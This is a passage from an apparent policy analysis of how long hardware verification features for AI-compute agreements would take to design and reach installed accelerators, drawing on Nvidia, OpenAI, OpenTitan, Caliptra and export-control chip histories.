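Jalapeño's package taped out only a month after Rubin's, but its volume production is due about a year later. Possible causes include a respin already in progress, OpenAI's inexperience as a chipmaker, and supply. iXBT's *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive was still discussing HBM and factory capacity with suppliers in South Korea and Taiwan in November 2026, a year after tape-out. It also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the average price of HBM could rise by 121 per cent in 2027.

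Nvidia has reserved much of its supply years ahead. Its purchase commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that $203 billion of this falls in the fiscal year ending in January 2028 and $92 billion in the year after. Shortages do not slow a feature already included in a planned chip, because the chip uses memory and packaging that its maker has booked anyway. But a respin, or a separate chip from a newcomer, may have to wait for capacity that others have reserved.

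### Yearly releases and overlapping designs

Nvidia says it has an annual product cadence, which is compatible with a design cycle of several years because several teams work in parallel. If each generation takes three years and one is released every year, then at any moment one is in architecture, another is in detailed design or layout, and a third is in the factory or in testing. OpenAI already works this way. In August 2026, a corrected version of Jalapeño was in the factory, the next generation was "deep in development", and the one after it was "taking shape".

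The wait for a new function therefore depends on when it is ready. Suppose a company freezes each design six to twelve months before tape-out and sells the first chips a year after tape-out, as Nvidia did with Rubin. A function ready on the day of the freeze goes on sale 1.5 to 2 years later, but one that misses the freeze by a week waits an extra year. The wait at one company can thus range from 1.5 to 3 years, in addition to the time needed to develop the function.

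A short delay in writing a specification may therefore not delay the feature, or may delay it by a full year. An agreement that requires the feature in every leading accelerator also has to wait for the company whose production schedule fits worst, so Petrie and Aarne's upper figure of four years remains plausible.

### Which generations are probably past their freeze

*Nvidia Rubin architecture taped out with six chips at TSMC* (Ali, 2025) reports that Nvidia's roadmap has Rubin Ultra following Rubin in 2027. The roadmap also has a generation called Feynman in 2028. The table applies Rubin's timing to each year, with first sales in August. Every date in its middle columns is inferred from one earlier chip and the assumed freeze, and no company has confirmed any of them.

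| First sales | Inferred tape-out | Inferred freeze | Likely state in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 (Rubin Ultra) | August 2026 | August 2025 to February 2026 | Closed |
| August 2028 (Feynman) | August 2027 | August 2026 to February 2027 | Closed or about to close |
| August 2029 (successor) | August 2028 | August 2027 to February 2028 | Open |

By this estimate, a feature that Nvidia has not yet begun to consider would first appear in 2029. The 2028 chips might include it if Nvidia freezes their design at the late end of the range and the feature's design is ready within weeks, but few verification proposals are that far along. If Nvidia freezes the design of the 2029 chips unusually early, a specification delivered in late 2027 could also be too late for those.

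A postponed launch would not necessarily allow changes to a chip's design. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted rumours that Nvidia's Kyber racks would slip from 2027 to 2028, which the company did not address when it said its roadmap was intact. Problems with a rack can delay sales after its chips are finished, in which case the extra year would not help to add a feature that needs new silicon.

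Custom chip designs may stay open to changes until later. HotHardware reports that the successor to Jalapeño, OpenAI's custom chip, is due in 2028. If the supply-chain sources quoted by iXBT are right, OpenAI was still considering which TSMC process to use in November 2026. Engineers can't complete a layout before they know the process, so there may still be time to add a feature. A customer that designs its own accelerator also decides what goes into it. But because Jalapeño is built for inference, adding a feature to its successor would do little to verify limits on training.

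### How large a change the feature needs

Some features don't need a new compute die. The times below run from the decision to make the change until customers can get the chips. They are based on the examples above and rough inference.

| Change | What the maker must redo | Likely time | What it could do for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse settings | The final programming of each chip | Weeks, for chips still in the factory | Switch on a function that designers included but left dormant |
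| Some metal layers | A few masks and the last part of wafer processing | 3–6 months | Repair a faulty connection in a security block |
| Full respin of a die | All masks, wafer processing and testing | 9–15 months | Extend a function that already exists |
| New chiplet beside an unchanged compute die | A small die, and perhaps the package | 1.5–2 years | Add a separate processor that checks traffic or holds keys |
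| New compute die | Everything | 2–3 years or more | Observe or control the computation from inside |

Fuses are tiny links that the maker sets permanently during final testing. They can enable circuits already on the chip but can't create new ones. Metal layers are the wiring above the transistors. The factory adds them last, so it can hold half-finished wafers and complete them with new masks. Nvidia may have corrected Blackwell within months this way, if the layers it changed were upper ones. A team can use new wiring to reconnect existing transistors, but it can't add a security block unless the designers left spare circuits.

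Jalapeño had a larger revision. According to Shan and colleagues, the corrected version was in the factory nine months after the original tape-out and should deliver about 25 per cent more performance per watt. They also report much better tracing, the recording of what the chip does as it runs. OpenAI wants tracing for tuning its software, but a verifier would need similar records. This suggests that a respin could strengthen a monitoring function already in the first version, and that a chipmaker planning a respin for other reasons could include such an improvement at little extra cost.

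Adding a chiplet looks like the most promising way to provide a separate checking processor. Petrie and Aarne list a "guarantee chiplet" among their options. In Jalapeño, a separate chiplet already handles the network links to other accelerators, so a new version of it could inspect the traffic without changes to the compute die. A new chiplet would take an estimated 1.5 to 2 years, with six to twelve months to design a small die and a year to manufacture and qualify it. If the compute die had no suitable connection, or the package had no free space, the chiplet would have to wait for the next chip generation.

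Using a chiplet would also give up some security. Petrie and Aarne point out that when the checking processor is on the main chip, the same mask produces its circuits and the accelerator's, so it's hard to divert accelerators before the processor is added. A chiplet joins the compute die only at packaging, so a dishonest manufacturer could leave it out of part of a batch. Inspectors would then have to watch the packaging plant or check finished parts. An agreement between rivals might still need the integrated version, despite its longer lead time, even if a chiplet were good enough for tracking exports.

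### AI-assisted design

If AI systems could design chips much faster, all these estimates would shrink. The best-documented results so far concern circuit size. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips*, a November 2026 account of work by OpenAI and the chipmaker AMD, reports that OpenAI's models reduced the area of Jalapeño's vector unit by 13 per cent and of its matrix unit by 10 per cent. Shan and colleagues had given figures of 8 and 10 per cent in August. The manufactured chip confirmed the savings, which apply only to those units. AMD improved combined measures of power, speed and area by up to 14 per cent for blocks of a coming GPU, and has sent a design containing some of the new circuits for manufacture.

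The evidence on time is weaker and comes mostly from OpenAI. The company says its models achieved improvements worth about a year of additional engineering in less than five months. It also credits them with part of Jalapeño's nine-month design. Its president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the degree of compression "was very surprising to us", All About Circuits reported. No one has published a comparison with a similar project that didn't use AI. OpenAI could also draw on Broadcom's experience, and Shan and colleagues mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and an excellent team. The models probably saved time, but it isn't possible to say how many months.

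They may also have shortened the work that follows the first samples. OpenAI says its Codex programming tool helped engineers bring three unplanned models to high performance on Jalapeño within two months. Better software can make a chip useful sooner, but making the masks and wafers takes as long as before. If AI halved a two-year design period and the stages after tape-out still took a year, the total would fall from three years to two, and even faster design could not bring it below about one year.

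A verification feature might benefit less than an arithmetic unit. When OpenAI's models rewrote AMD's circuits, they had to preserve the existing function, so engineers could use standard tools to compare the new version with the old. A new security function has no old version to compare against, and it must withstand deliberate attack. Hardwareluxx describes one experiment closer to this problem, in which the models worked from written specifications to produce new versions of small open-source processors, including Ibex, the processor inside the open security block OpenTitan. But chipmakers can already get Ibex for free, and most of the work is connecting a security block to the accelerator and testing the whole against attack.

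## How quickly new chips replace old ones in AI training

Once chips with a verification feature are on sale, the rest of the lead time is displacement time, the time they take to replace older chips in AI training. Petrie and Aarne use a figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years, which comes from Epoch AI's chart of installed Nvidia chips.

### Where the 2.7 to 3.9 years come from

Nvidia does not publish how many chips of each type are in use, so Epoch AI estimated the numbers from its own dataset of large AI data centres and Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue. It took the chips that entered service in the known data centres each quarter and estimated what they had cost, assuming that prices fall by 30 per cent a year. These chips accounted for only about a fifth of the spending, so Epoch assumed that the missing data centres had bought the same mix and scaled up the numbers to match Nvidia's revenue.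 It then multiplied the number of chips by their speed and subtracted those likely to have failed, assuming an average life of five years.

By this method, installed Nvidia computing power grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019, doubling roughly every ten months, and equalled about four million H100s by the end of 2024. The growth rate barely changed when the researchers assumed an average chip life of three or nine years, or left out the largest cluster in each quarter. The split between chip generations is less certain because it is based on only the fifth of spending that they could trace.

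The table shows the percentage of installed Nvidia computing power in older chips during two changes of generation. Time is counted from the quarter in which the new chips first appear in the data.

| Time since the new chips appeared | Ampere replacing Volta (from spring 2020) | Hopper replacing Ampere (from early 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Same quarter | 96% | 97% |
| 1 year | 51% | 51% |
| 1.75 years | 27% | 23% |
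| 2.75 years | 11% | Data end |
| 3.75 years | 4% | Data end |

Petrie and Aarne give no calculation for their range, but it fits the Ampere column. If they read the chart this way, they treated a generation as no longer useful for frontier development once its share of installed computing power had fallen to about 4–10%. That cut-off is a judgement, and the data cover only one change of generation for long enough to test it.

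Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a chip generation falls below half of the total about four years after its introduction. Petrie and Aarne's upper figure is similar, but they count from the launch of the replacement chips.

### The share with the feature

A simple model gives similar results. Suppose installed computing power doubles every D months, every new chip carries the feature from launch, and nobody retires an old chip. If the total at launch is 1, it is 2^(t/D) after t months. The old chips still contribute 1, so the share with the feature is:

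share = 1 − 2^(−t/D)

With D = 10 months, newer chips' share is 50 per cent after 10 months, 75 per cent after 20 and 90 per cent after about 33. For the intervals in the table, the model gives older chips shares of 44, 23, 10 and 4 per cent. These are close to the real shares except in the first year, when displacement was slower than the model predicts.

New chips replace old ones gradually, partly because chipmakers keep selling the old generation for a while. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips supplied about 8 per cent of the computing power Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2022, their first on the market, then 42 per cent and 70 per cent in the next two quarters. Nvidia was still selling some Ampere chips at the end of 2023. Installation also takes time, and Hopper does not appear in the data on installed chips until early 2023, about half a year after the first sales. The lead-time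 model counts displacement time from sales rather than installation, so its dates need roughly six months added.

### Growth since the chart

The chart ends in 2024 and omits Google's TPUs. Later estimates cover several makers and mostly show faster growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, after the stock had tripled in a year. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.)

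In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. There were signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. These figures measure quarterly additions rather than the total stock, but under steady growth both rise at the same rate. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Both the 2.5 and 2.6 figures imply a doubling time of about nine months.

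With D = 9 months, the share with the feature reaches 50 per cent after 9 months, 75 per cent after 18 and 90 per cent after 30. The cut-offs on which Petrie and Aarne's range seems to be based would be reached after 2.4 and 3.5 years. Adding six months for slow early sales and installation gives 2.9 to 4 years, so their range still roughly holds. If Nvidia first sold the feature in August 2029, the date inferred earlier on the assumption that work has not begun, older chips would fall to a tenth of the total in about mid-2032.

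### Reaching the largest training runs

Developers fill their newest data centres with the newest chips they can get, and sales shift quickly to new models. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the B300, a recent version of Blackwell, already accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below ten per cent.

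Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. OpenAI had therefore been using at least three-quarters of it for less than a year. Blackwell chips made up most of the total, about a year after Nvidia began selling them in volume. The Blackwell share is partly an assumption, because the estimate converts OpenAI's power capacity into chips using Nvidia's overall sales mix, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains.

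A developer that quadruples its computing power each year doubles it every six months. In the model, three-quarters of its computing power would have the feature after one year and 94 per cent after two. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown almost as fast, doubling every seven months since August 2024. The feature could probably reach many of the largest training runs within about a year of the first sales.

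That would be enough for some purposes. A government that wanted developers to prove they had tested a model before training it further could require them to use chips with the feature for their largest runs. Developers who wanted the fastest hardware would be buying those chips anyway. But this would cover only the runs that developers chose to do on the new chips.

### Covering the chips that remain

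A state that intends to cheat can use its old chips. The share formula is a poor measure of this danger because the share of old chips falls while their number hardly changes. Even when nine-tenths of the world's computing power has the feature, nearly all the chips made before it was introduced could still be working.

The remaining tenth could be more than enough for large-scale AI training. Even one per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000, twice the 100,000 that Colossus 1 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre at the time, had in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the stock kept growing 2.5 times a year until August 2029, nearly 600 million H100-equivalents without the feature would be in place when the first chips with it went on sale. Electricity shortages might well prevent that much growth, but the old stock would still be very large.

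The slower speed of old chips limits cheating less than one might expect. An A100, from the Ampere generation, has a little under a third of an H100's peak speed in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses for comparisons. But the A100s and closely related A800s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 total about 320,000 H100-equivalents, or three times Colossus 1 in September 2024. A state cheating with old chips would need more chips, electricity and time, and might struggle to link the chips efficiently.

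With distributed training, the chips wouldn't all need to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of how small each site might be. Twenty such sites could together hold 100,000 H100s, as many as Colossus 1. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most AI computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller developers. Even if every large training run at those five companies used chips with a verification feature, a government could still assemble a secret run from chips elsewhere.

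Whether old chips ever become harmless depends on what the agreement forbids. If the aim is to stop a cheat from overtaking the leading developers, old chips become less of a threat with time. The record for computing power at a single site is doubling every seven months, so a cluster that matched the record at launch would have only about a twentieth of it 30 months later. But if the agreement sets a fixed limit on the computation in a training run, chips that can break the limit in 2029 can still break it in 2032. A successful agreement might even keep old chips useful for longer, because they would not fall further behind once the frontier stopped growing.

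Under a fixed limit, the range of 2.7 to 3.9 years is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate, unless the parties can account for the old chips another way.

### Slower growth and longer use

Growth has the largest effect on the share. The table applies the formula to different growth rates and leaves out the six months allowed for slow early sales and installation.

| Annual growth of installed computing power | Doubling time | 50% with feature | 75% | 90% | 95% |
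|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (as in 2025) | 7.6 months | 8 months | 15 months | 25 months | 33 months |
| 2.5 times (late 2026) | 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 30 months | 39 months |
| 2.3 times (the Nvidia chart) | 10 months | 10 months | 20 months | 33 months | 43 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 40 months | 52 months |
| 1.5 times | 20.5 months | 21 months | 41 months | 68 months | 89 months |

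A slowdown before the early 2030s is quite possible. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year and already consumed most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. It saw no guarantee of rapid growth after 2026. Chips have been getting about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so the stock would still grow if spending levelled off. But if spending on chips grew 2.5-fold a year until the feature went on sale and then stopped rising, chips with the feature would take almost five years to make up 90 per cent of the stock, instead of two and a half.

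Longer use of old chips changes the share less, because the formula already assumes that nobody retires any. Epoch AI also leaves retirements out of its sales database, and expects them to have little effect because the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock. Longer use has more effect on the number of chips available to a cheater. Estimates of a GPU's life range from three years to more than nine. If the last chips without the feature went into service in 2029, they would last on average until 2034 with a five-year life, or until 2038 with a nine-year life.

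Old chips also remain valuable when supply is short. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which opened in 2024. This suggests that a government shouldn't count on operators scrapping old chips early, though it doesn't prove that frontier training still needs them, since Anthropic may use Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers.

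### Chipmakers that adopt late or never

Nvidia's chips provide just over 60 per cent of total computing power, according to Epoch AI, with Google and Amazon making up much of the remainder. If Nvidia alone adopted the feature and its share of sales stayed at 60 per cent, coverage would approach but never exceed 60 per cent.

If Nvidia went first and all the other makers followed a year later, coverage would reach 90 per cent after 36 months instead of 30. If they followed two years later, it would take 45 months. The 90 per cent date slips by less than the makers' delay because their unprotected chips soon become a small part of a growing total. The parties could therefore start with Nvidia without losing much time, as long as the others did follow. Google's share is growing quickly, though. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents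 of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before.

Chips designed in China are harder to cover, because an American rule or a voluntary change by Nvidia would not apply to them. In the third quarter of 2024, Huawei's Ascend chips supplied computing power equal to about 45,000 H100s, roughly 3 per cent of the total sold by the five makers that Epoch AI tracked. Even at that rate, Huawei would have needed less than seven months to supply as much computing power as Colossus 1 had in September 2024. The estimate of Huawei's sales is rough, and its output may have changed a great deal since.

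The proportions are very different inside China. Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, supplied about 41,000 H100-equivalents in the same quarter, slightly less than Huawei's chips did. Some other Nvidia chips are smuggled in and would be missing from an official count. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

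A treaty between the United States and China requires a separate estimate of coverage for each country, because coverage in China could stall even while worldwide coverage passed 90 per cent.

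## How long earlier security features took to reach chips

A chipmaker's product schedule shows how long a finished security function will take to reach a chip, but not how long the function takes to develop. Baker and colleagues treat these steps as separate open problems. The first is to develop thoroughly vetted, open-source hardware for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and the second is to get it into the leading AI chips. A few earlier projects published enough dated announcements to measure how long one or both steps took.

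### OpenTitan

OpenTitan, the open-source security block, has the longest public record. Google began shipping devices with security chips from outside suppliers in 2009. By 2014 it wanted its own design because suppliers gave it little or no access to their source code. Rival governments would also worry about relying on code they couldn't inspect, so several verification proposals would build on open designs like OpenTitan.

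OpenTitan started from scratch in 2018, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), or in 2019, according to *A major milestone for OpenTitan* (2023) by lowRISC, the Cambridge non-profit that hosts the project. In *OpenTitan at One Year* (December 2020), Google named Nuvoton as the maker of the first chip and promised news of a tape-out "in the coming months".

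News of OpenTitan's design freeze took two and a half years to arrive. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) records that the team reached the freeze in April 2023 and released the finished logic for layout and manufacture on 15 June. By then, more than 40,000 tests were running every night. Testing was a large part of the job because faults in a security block's circuits are permanent.

Manufacturing went roughly to plan. Google expected samples by the end of 2023, and the project had validated chips by 13 February 2024, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan® Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024). The same announcement dates tape-out to June 2023, but the timeline on the OpenTitan website dates it to November. June is probably when the logic was released, since the layout was still to be done. Either way, going from finished logic to validated chips took eight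 months.

Getting those chips into a product took another 25 months. By February 2025, Nuvoton had begun making the production version, and Google expected it in Chromebook laptops later that year and in data centres soon afterwards. The first Chromebooks with the chip arrived in March 2026. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) moved the data-centre date to later in 2026. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow?* noted that only a few Chromebook models had the chip.

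An accelerator would more likely use Darjeeling, the version of OpenTitan that goes inside a larger chip. The project announced an early release of it in November 2023, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (January 2026) reported that Darjeeling was in commercial production devices. That is about 26 months from a usable design to a product, much closer to the chipmakers' schedules than the seven or eight years the whole project took.

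Later designs should be faster because they reuse tested parts. lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) announces a small version for devices such as wearables, with design work planned for the second half of 2026 and testing due to finish in the first half of 2027. The first design took more than four years to reach that stage. But OpenTitan has missed several earlier target dates.

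Outside review can also lead to another round of manufacturing. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how researchers at the German security institute attacked OpenTitan chips with lasers and tried to extract keys by measuring the chips' physical emissions. The institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says the tests led to several hardening measures that will benefit future tape-outs.

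### Caliptra

Caliptra is a second open-source security block, designed from the start to go inside data-centre processors, GPUs and storage devices. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project and announced it on 18 October 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *Open Compute Project announces Caliptra, a new standard for trust in hardware*, 2022). They released version 0.5 of the specification and logic with the announcement, so they must have begun work earlier, and intervals counted from the announcement are a little too short.

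According to the roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the security firm NCC Group reviewed version 0.9 in August and September 2023, and version 1.0 followed in February 2024. Caliptra took 16 months to go from announcement to a finished first version, far less time than OpenTitan took.

One reason is that the first version did less. Caliptra 1.0 gave a chip an identity, recorded which firmware it had loaded and signed statements about both. Version 2.0, in April 2025, added a controller for the chip's fuses, a way to recover from damaged firmware, a small processor for code specific to each chip, and signatures designed to withstand future quantum computers. Version 2.1 followed that autumn with better protection for the keys that encrypt stored data. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) called it a complete security subsystem, so going from the first version to a complete one took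 about 20 months. Version 2.2 was still in development in August 2026, when CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed talks about its new features.

Size is not much of an obstacle. Microsoft counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete subsystem. Assuming four transistors per gate, a common rule of thumb, and excluding the subsystem's memory, that is less than a ten-thousandth of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

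Adoption has still been slow. *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024) reports that in April 2024 companies were already building version 1.0 into their designs but did not expect the first chips to reach the market until 2026. They allowed about two years or more even though the design was free and finished, and major chip designers were among its founders.

Some evidence suggests that the forecast was right. In October 2026 PUFsecurity (2026), which sells a component for storing a chip's secret keys, announced that its technology was in Caliptra products from ASPEED, a maker of server-management chips. This is a supplier's press release that gives no sales dates and doesn't mention Caliptra in any accelerator. Nvidia is a founder of Caliptra, which makes adoption in its GPUs plausible but doesn't show when it will happen.

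The lag also affects which version buyers get. If version 2.1 takes as long to reach the market as companies expected for 1.0, chips with it will appear in late 2027 at the earliest. A government that wanted a function missing from 2.1 would have to wait for a later version and then for chips that include it.

### Nvidia's confidential computing

In October 2018, Stavros Volos, Kapil Vaswani and Rodrigo Bruno published Graviton, a design for confidential computing on a GPU. They proposed modest changes to the parts of the GPU that receive commands and connect it to the rest of the computer, and none to the arithmetic cores. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, had a limited form of protected memory. Nvidia added full support for confidential computing in the H100, which it announced in March 2022 and began selling in servers that October.

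That makes four years from a published design to a product. Nvidia hasn't said when its own engineers started, and Graviton may not have prompted their work, so four years is only a rough measure of development time.

Buyers of the first H100s also had to wait for the software. Nvidia released it for early testing in mid-2023 and for general use in April 2024, about 18 months after the first sales. Chips with the necessary circuits were spreading through data centres during those 18 months, so the software delay overlapped with the replacement of older chips. For governance, CNAS similarly recommends putting the features in chips early and using them only when a need arises. But late software work may expose a fault in the circuits of chips already sold.

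At first the H100 could protect only workloads that ran on a single GPU. Large models need many GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators. The H100 cannot encrypt that traffic, so a later software mode that let a customer use all eight GPUs in a server still left the data passing between them unencrypted. Nvidia added NVLink encryption in Blackwell, which it announced in March 2024. In January 2026 it presented Vera Rubin as its first platform to offer confidential computing across an entire rack of 72 GPUs.

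The first Vera Rubin racks shipped in August 2026, almost four years after the first H100s. A training run on thousands of chips spans many racks, so the connections between racks need protection too. The date when a single GPU first supported confidential computing is therefore misleadingly early for an agreement about large training runs.

| | OpenTitan | Caliptra | Nvidia confidential computing |
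|---|---|---|---|
| Start or first proposal | 2018 | October 2022, when announced | October 2018, by outside researchers |
| Finished design | June 2023 | February 2024 (version 1.0) | Not public |
| First silicon | Validated by February 2024 | Not public | Not public; H100 announced in March 2022 |
| First product | March 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | October 2022; software for general use in April 2024 |
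| Start to first product | 7–8 years | About 3–4 years | 4 years, or 5.5 to general use |
| Finished design to first product | 2.7 years | About 2–3 years | Not public |

### Restrictions that took months

Nvidia has made other changes to its chips much faster. On 26 August 2022 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The order also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. A public rule followed on 7 October. By early November, sellers in China were offering the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip connection, NVLink, slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second.

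The A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 gigabytes a second each, so the reduction is equivalent to switching off four of them. Nvidia did not need to slow the arithmetic, because the rule applied only to chips above both limits. Nvidia modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800, and also cut the chip's performance in the high-precision arithmetic used for scientific computing.

In October 2023 the government closed this gap with limits based on computing performance, regardless of connection speed. Nvidia responded with the H20. It kept the H100's full connection speed and had more memory, but its peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI was only about 15 per cent of the H100's. The press reported details of the chip within about a month of the rule. Chinese distributors were taking orders by early February 2024, and larger deliveries followed in the spring.

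In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards intended for gamers, so Nvidia made its new RTX 3060 detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and run them at about half speed. It announced the limit on 18 February and began selling the card a week later. By the end of May it was shipping versions of three older models with the same limit.

| Product | What prompted it | On sale | Interval | Main change |
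|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Order of August 2022, public rule of October | By early November 2022 | About 10 weeks from the order, 1 month from the rule | Slower connections between chips |
| H800 | The same order and rule | In use by March 2023 | About 7 months from the order, 5 from the rule | Slower connections, weaker high-precision arithmetic |
| H20 | Rule of October 2023 | Orders by early February 2024 | Under 4 months to orders, longer to volume | Much less computing performance, more memory |
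| RTX 3060 | Nvidia's decision, date not public | 25 February 2021 | 1 week from the announcement | Half speed when the card detects Ethereum mining |
| Limited versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti | Extension of the RTX 3060 limit | Late May 2021 | About 3 months after the RTX 3060 | The same mining limit on existing models |

The one-month figure for the A800 understates the time Nvidia had, because the company had known the relevant limits since August. The week for the RTX 3060 doesn't include development, because Nvidia must have written and tested the limit before announcing it. Nvidia hasn't said how long that took.

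The mining limit is the closest of these to an AI verification feature, since the card had to recognise a particular use and respond to it. Nvidia described a secure check between the card's chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that controls the card from the computer), but within weeks the company accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on some machines. Miners found ways to recover much of the lost speed within months, and nearly all of it by May 2022. They had good financial reasons to try, but far fewer resources than a state would have.

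The reductions in the export chips have proved more durable, since there is no widely known way to restore an A800's missing connection speed. Buyers instead adapted to the limits, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s using software designed to make the most of their slower connections. A hardware restriction introduced quickly can therefore remain technically effective without achieving everything the government wanted.

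### What explains the gap

In these cases, reducing or disabling something a chip already did took months, while adding a new security function took years. The export variants took one to seven months from the order or rule to sale or use, or two to seven if the A800 is counted from the August order. The three security projects took about three to eight years from their first known dates to a product.

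Engineering explains part of the difference. Chipmakers routinely build in ways to turn off parts of a chip, so they can sell chips with a faulty unit as cheaper models. Using those controls to slow a chip down requires little new design. A security function, however, has to work even when someone is trying to break it, and it usually needs new firmware, a way to install secret keys in the factory, and software for the customer.

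This distinction also applies to operating licences. Stopping a chip that has no valid licence is similar to the restrictions that were quick to add. It takes longer to make the chip accept only genuine licences when its owner wants to forge them. A maker could probably ship a crude licence system quickly on chips with suitable controls, but the mining limit suggests that it might not last long.

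The amount of new work seems to matter more than openness in explaining the slow cases, and the evidence that openness caused delays is weak. OpenTitan and Caliptra both had to be published and opened to scrutiny, but Caliptra was public from its first announced version and reached 1.0 in 16 months. Nvidia's confidential computing took years even though outsiders can't inspect the circuits. A government could therefore insist on an auditable design without necessarily adding years, especially if it started with one of the existing open blocks.

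CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for adequate hardware security looks reasonable against these cases, but only if firms build on parts that already exist. Caliptra's first version took about 18 months. OpenTitan started from nothing and, if work began early in 2018, took more than four years just to finish its logic. None of these projects was trying to convince a rival state with physical control of the chips, so a feature meant to do that could take longer than any of them.

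### How much a deadline might save

Three projects are too few to support an average, and they aren't independent. Google worked on both open blocks, and Nvidia helped found Caliptra while developing confidential computing for its own GPUs. All three projects also reached the market or came close. The sample leaves out features that companies abandoned, so it probably makes security development look more reliable than it is.

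The opposite bias may be just as large, because nobody was working to an emergency deadline. OpenTitan's 25 months from validated chips to laptops look especially easy to shorten. Some of that time went into preparing production silicon, but the chip also had to fit into Google's and its partners' product plans. A government willing to pay for early production and guarantee sales might have saved a year or more. The eight months of layout, manufacture and testing could be shortened much less.

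Nvidia produced the export variants quickly, probably in part because it stood to lose sales in China every month it had nothing legal to sell there. CNAS proposes using the same incentive for security features, by promising chipmakers access to export markets if they add an agreed set of protections. This might persuade a company to give the work its best engineers and reserve a place for the function in its next design, but adding a new security function would still take more than changing a few settings.

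A crash programme would gain most by starting with a finished block. If Nvidia chose an existing version of Caliptra in January 2027, it would have seven to thirteen months, based on the inferred freeze dates, to fit the block into the chips due in August 2029. A new specification that took as long as Caliptra 1.0 would be ready in May 2028, three months after the latest inferred freeze for those chips. It would have to wait for the 2030 generation.

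## What firmware can add to chips that already exist

A firmware update can reach accelerators already in use, but what it can add depends on the security parts they contain.

### Security parts on current accelerators

According to Nvidia, its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the Volta generation. Turing and Ampere chips added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to make a security check fail. Hopper, the H100's generation, added measured boot, which records the firmware a chip has loaded. It also put the root of trust, on which all later security checks depend, on the GPU itself.

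*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the parts work in those two generations. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists attestation and confidential computing for the newer Rubin chips as well. The table also uses the H100's product brief and Ansari's account of the chip's performance counters, circuits that count events inside it.

| Part | On recent Nvidia chips | Use in verification | Main limit |
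|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Fused onto the GPU in manufacture | Shows which chip is replying | Useless if someone extracts the key |
| Secure boot | The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed | Stops an owner from deleting a restriction | Outsiders can't write the firmware |
| Rollback protection | Listed for the H100 | Stops an owner from restoring older firmware | Works only once the owner has installed the new version |
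| Attestation | Same process for single Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Shows that a chip has installed an update | Usually happens once, at start-up |
| Confidential computing | Up to eight GPUs on Hopper and Blackwell, a rack of 72 on Rubin | Protects a record of the workload from the machine's owner | Large training runs span many racks |
| Performance counters | Count operations, memory accesses and data traffic | Could show how much a chip has computed | Off in full confidential mode |

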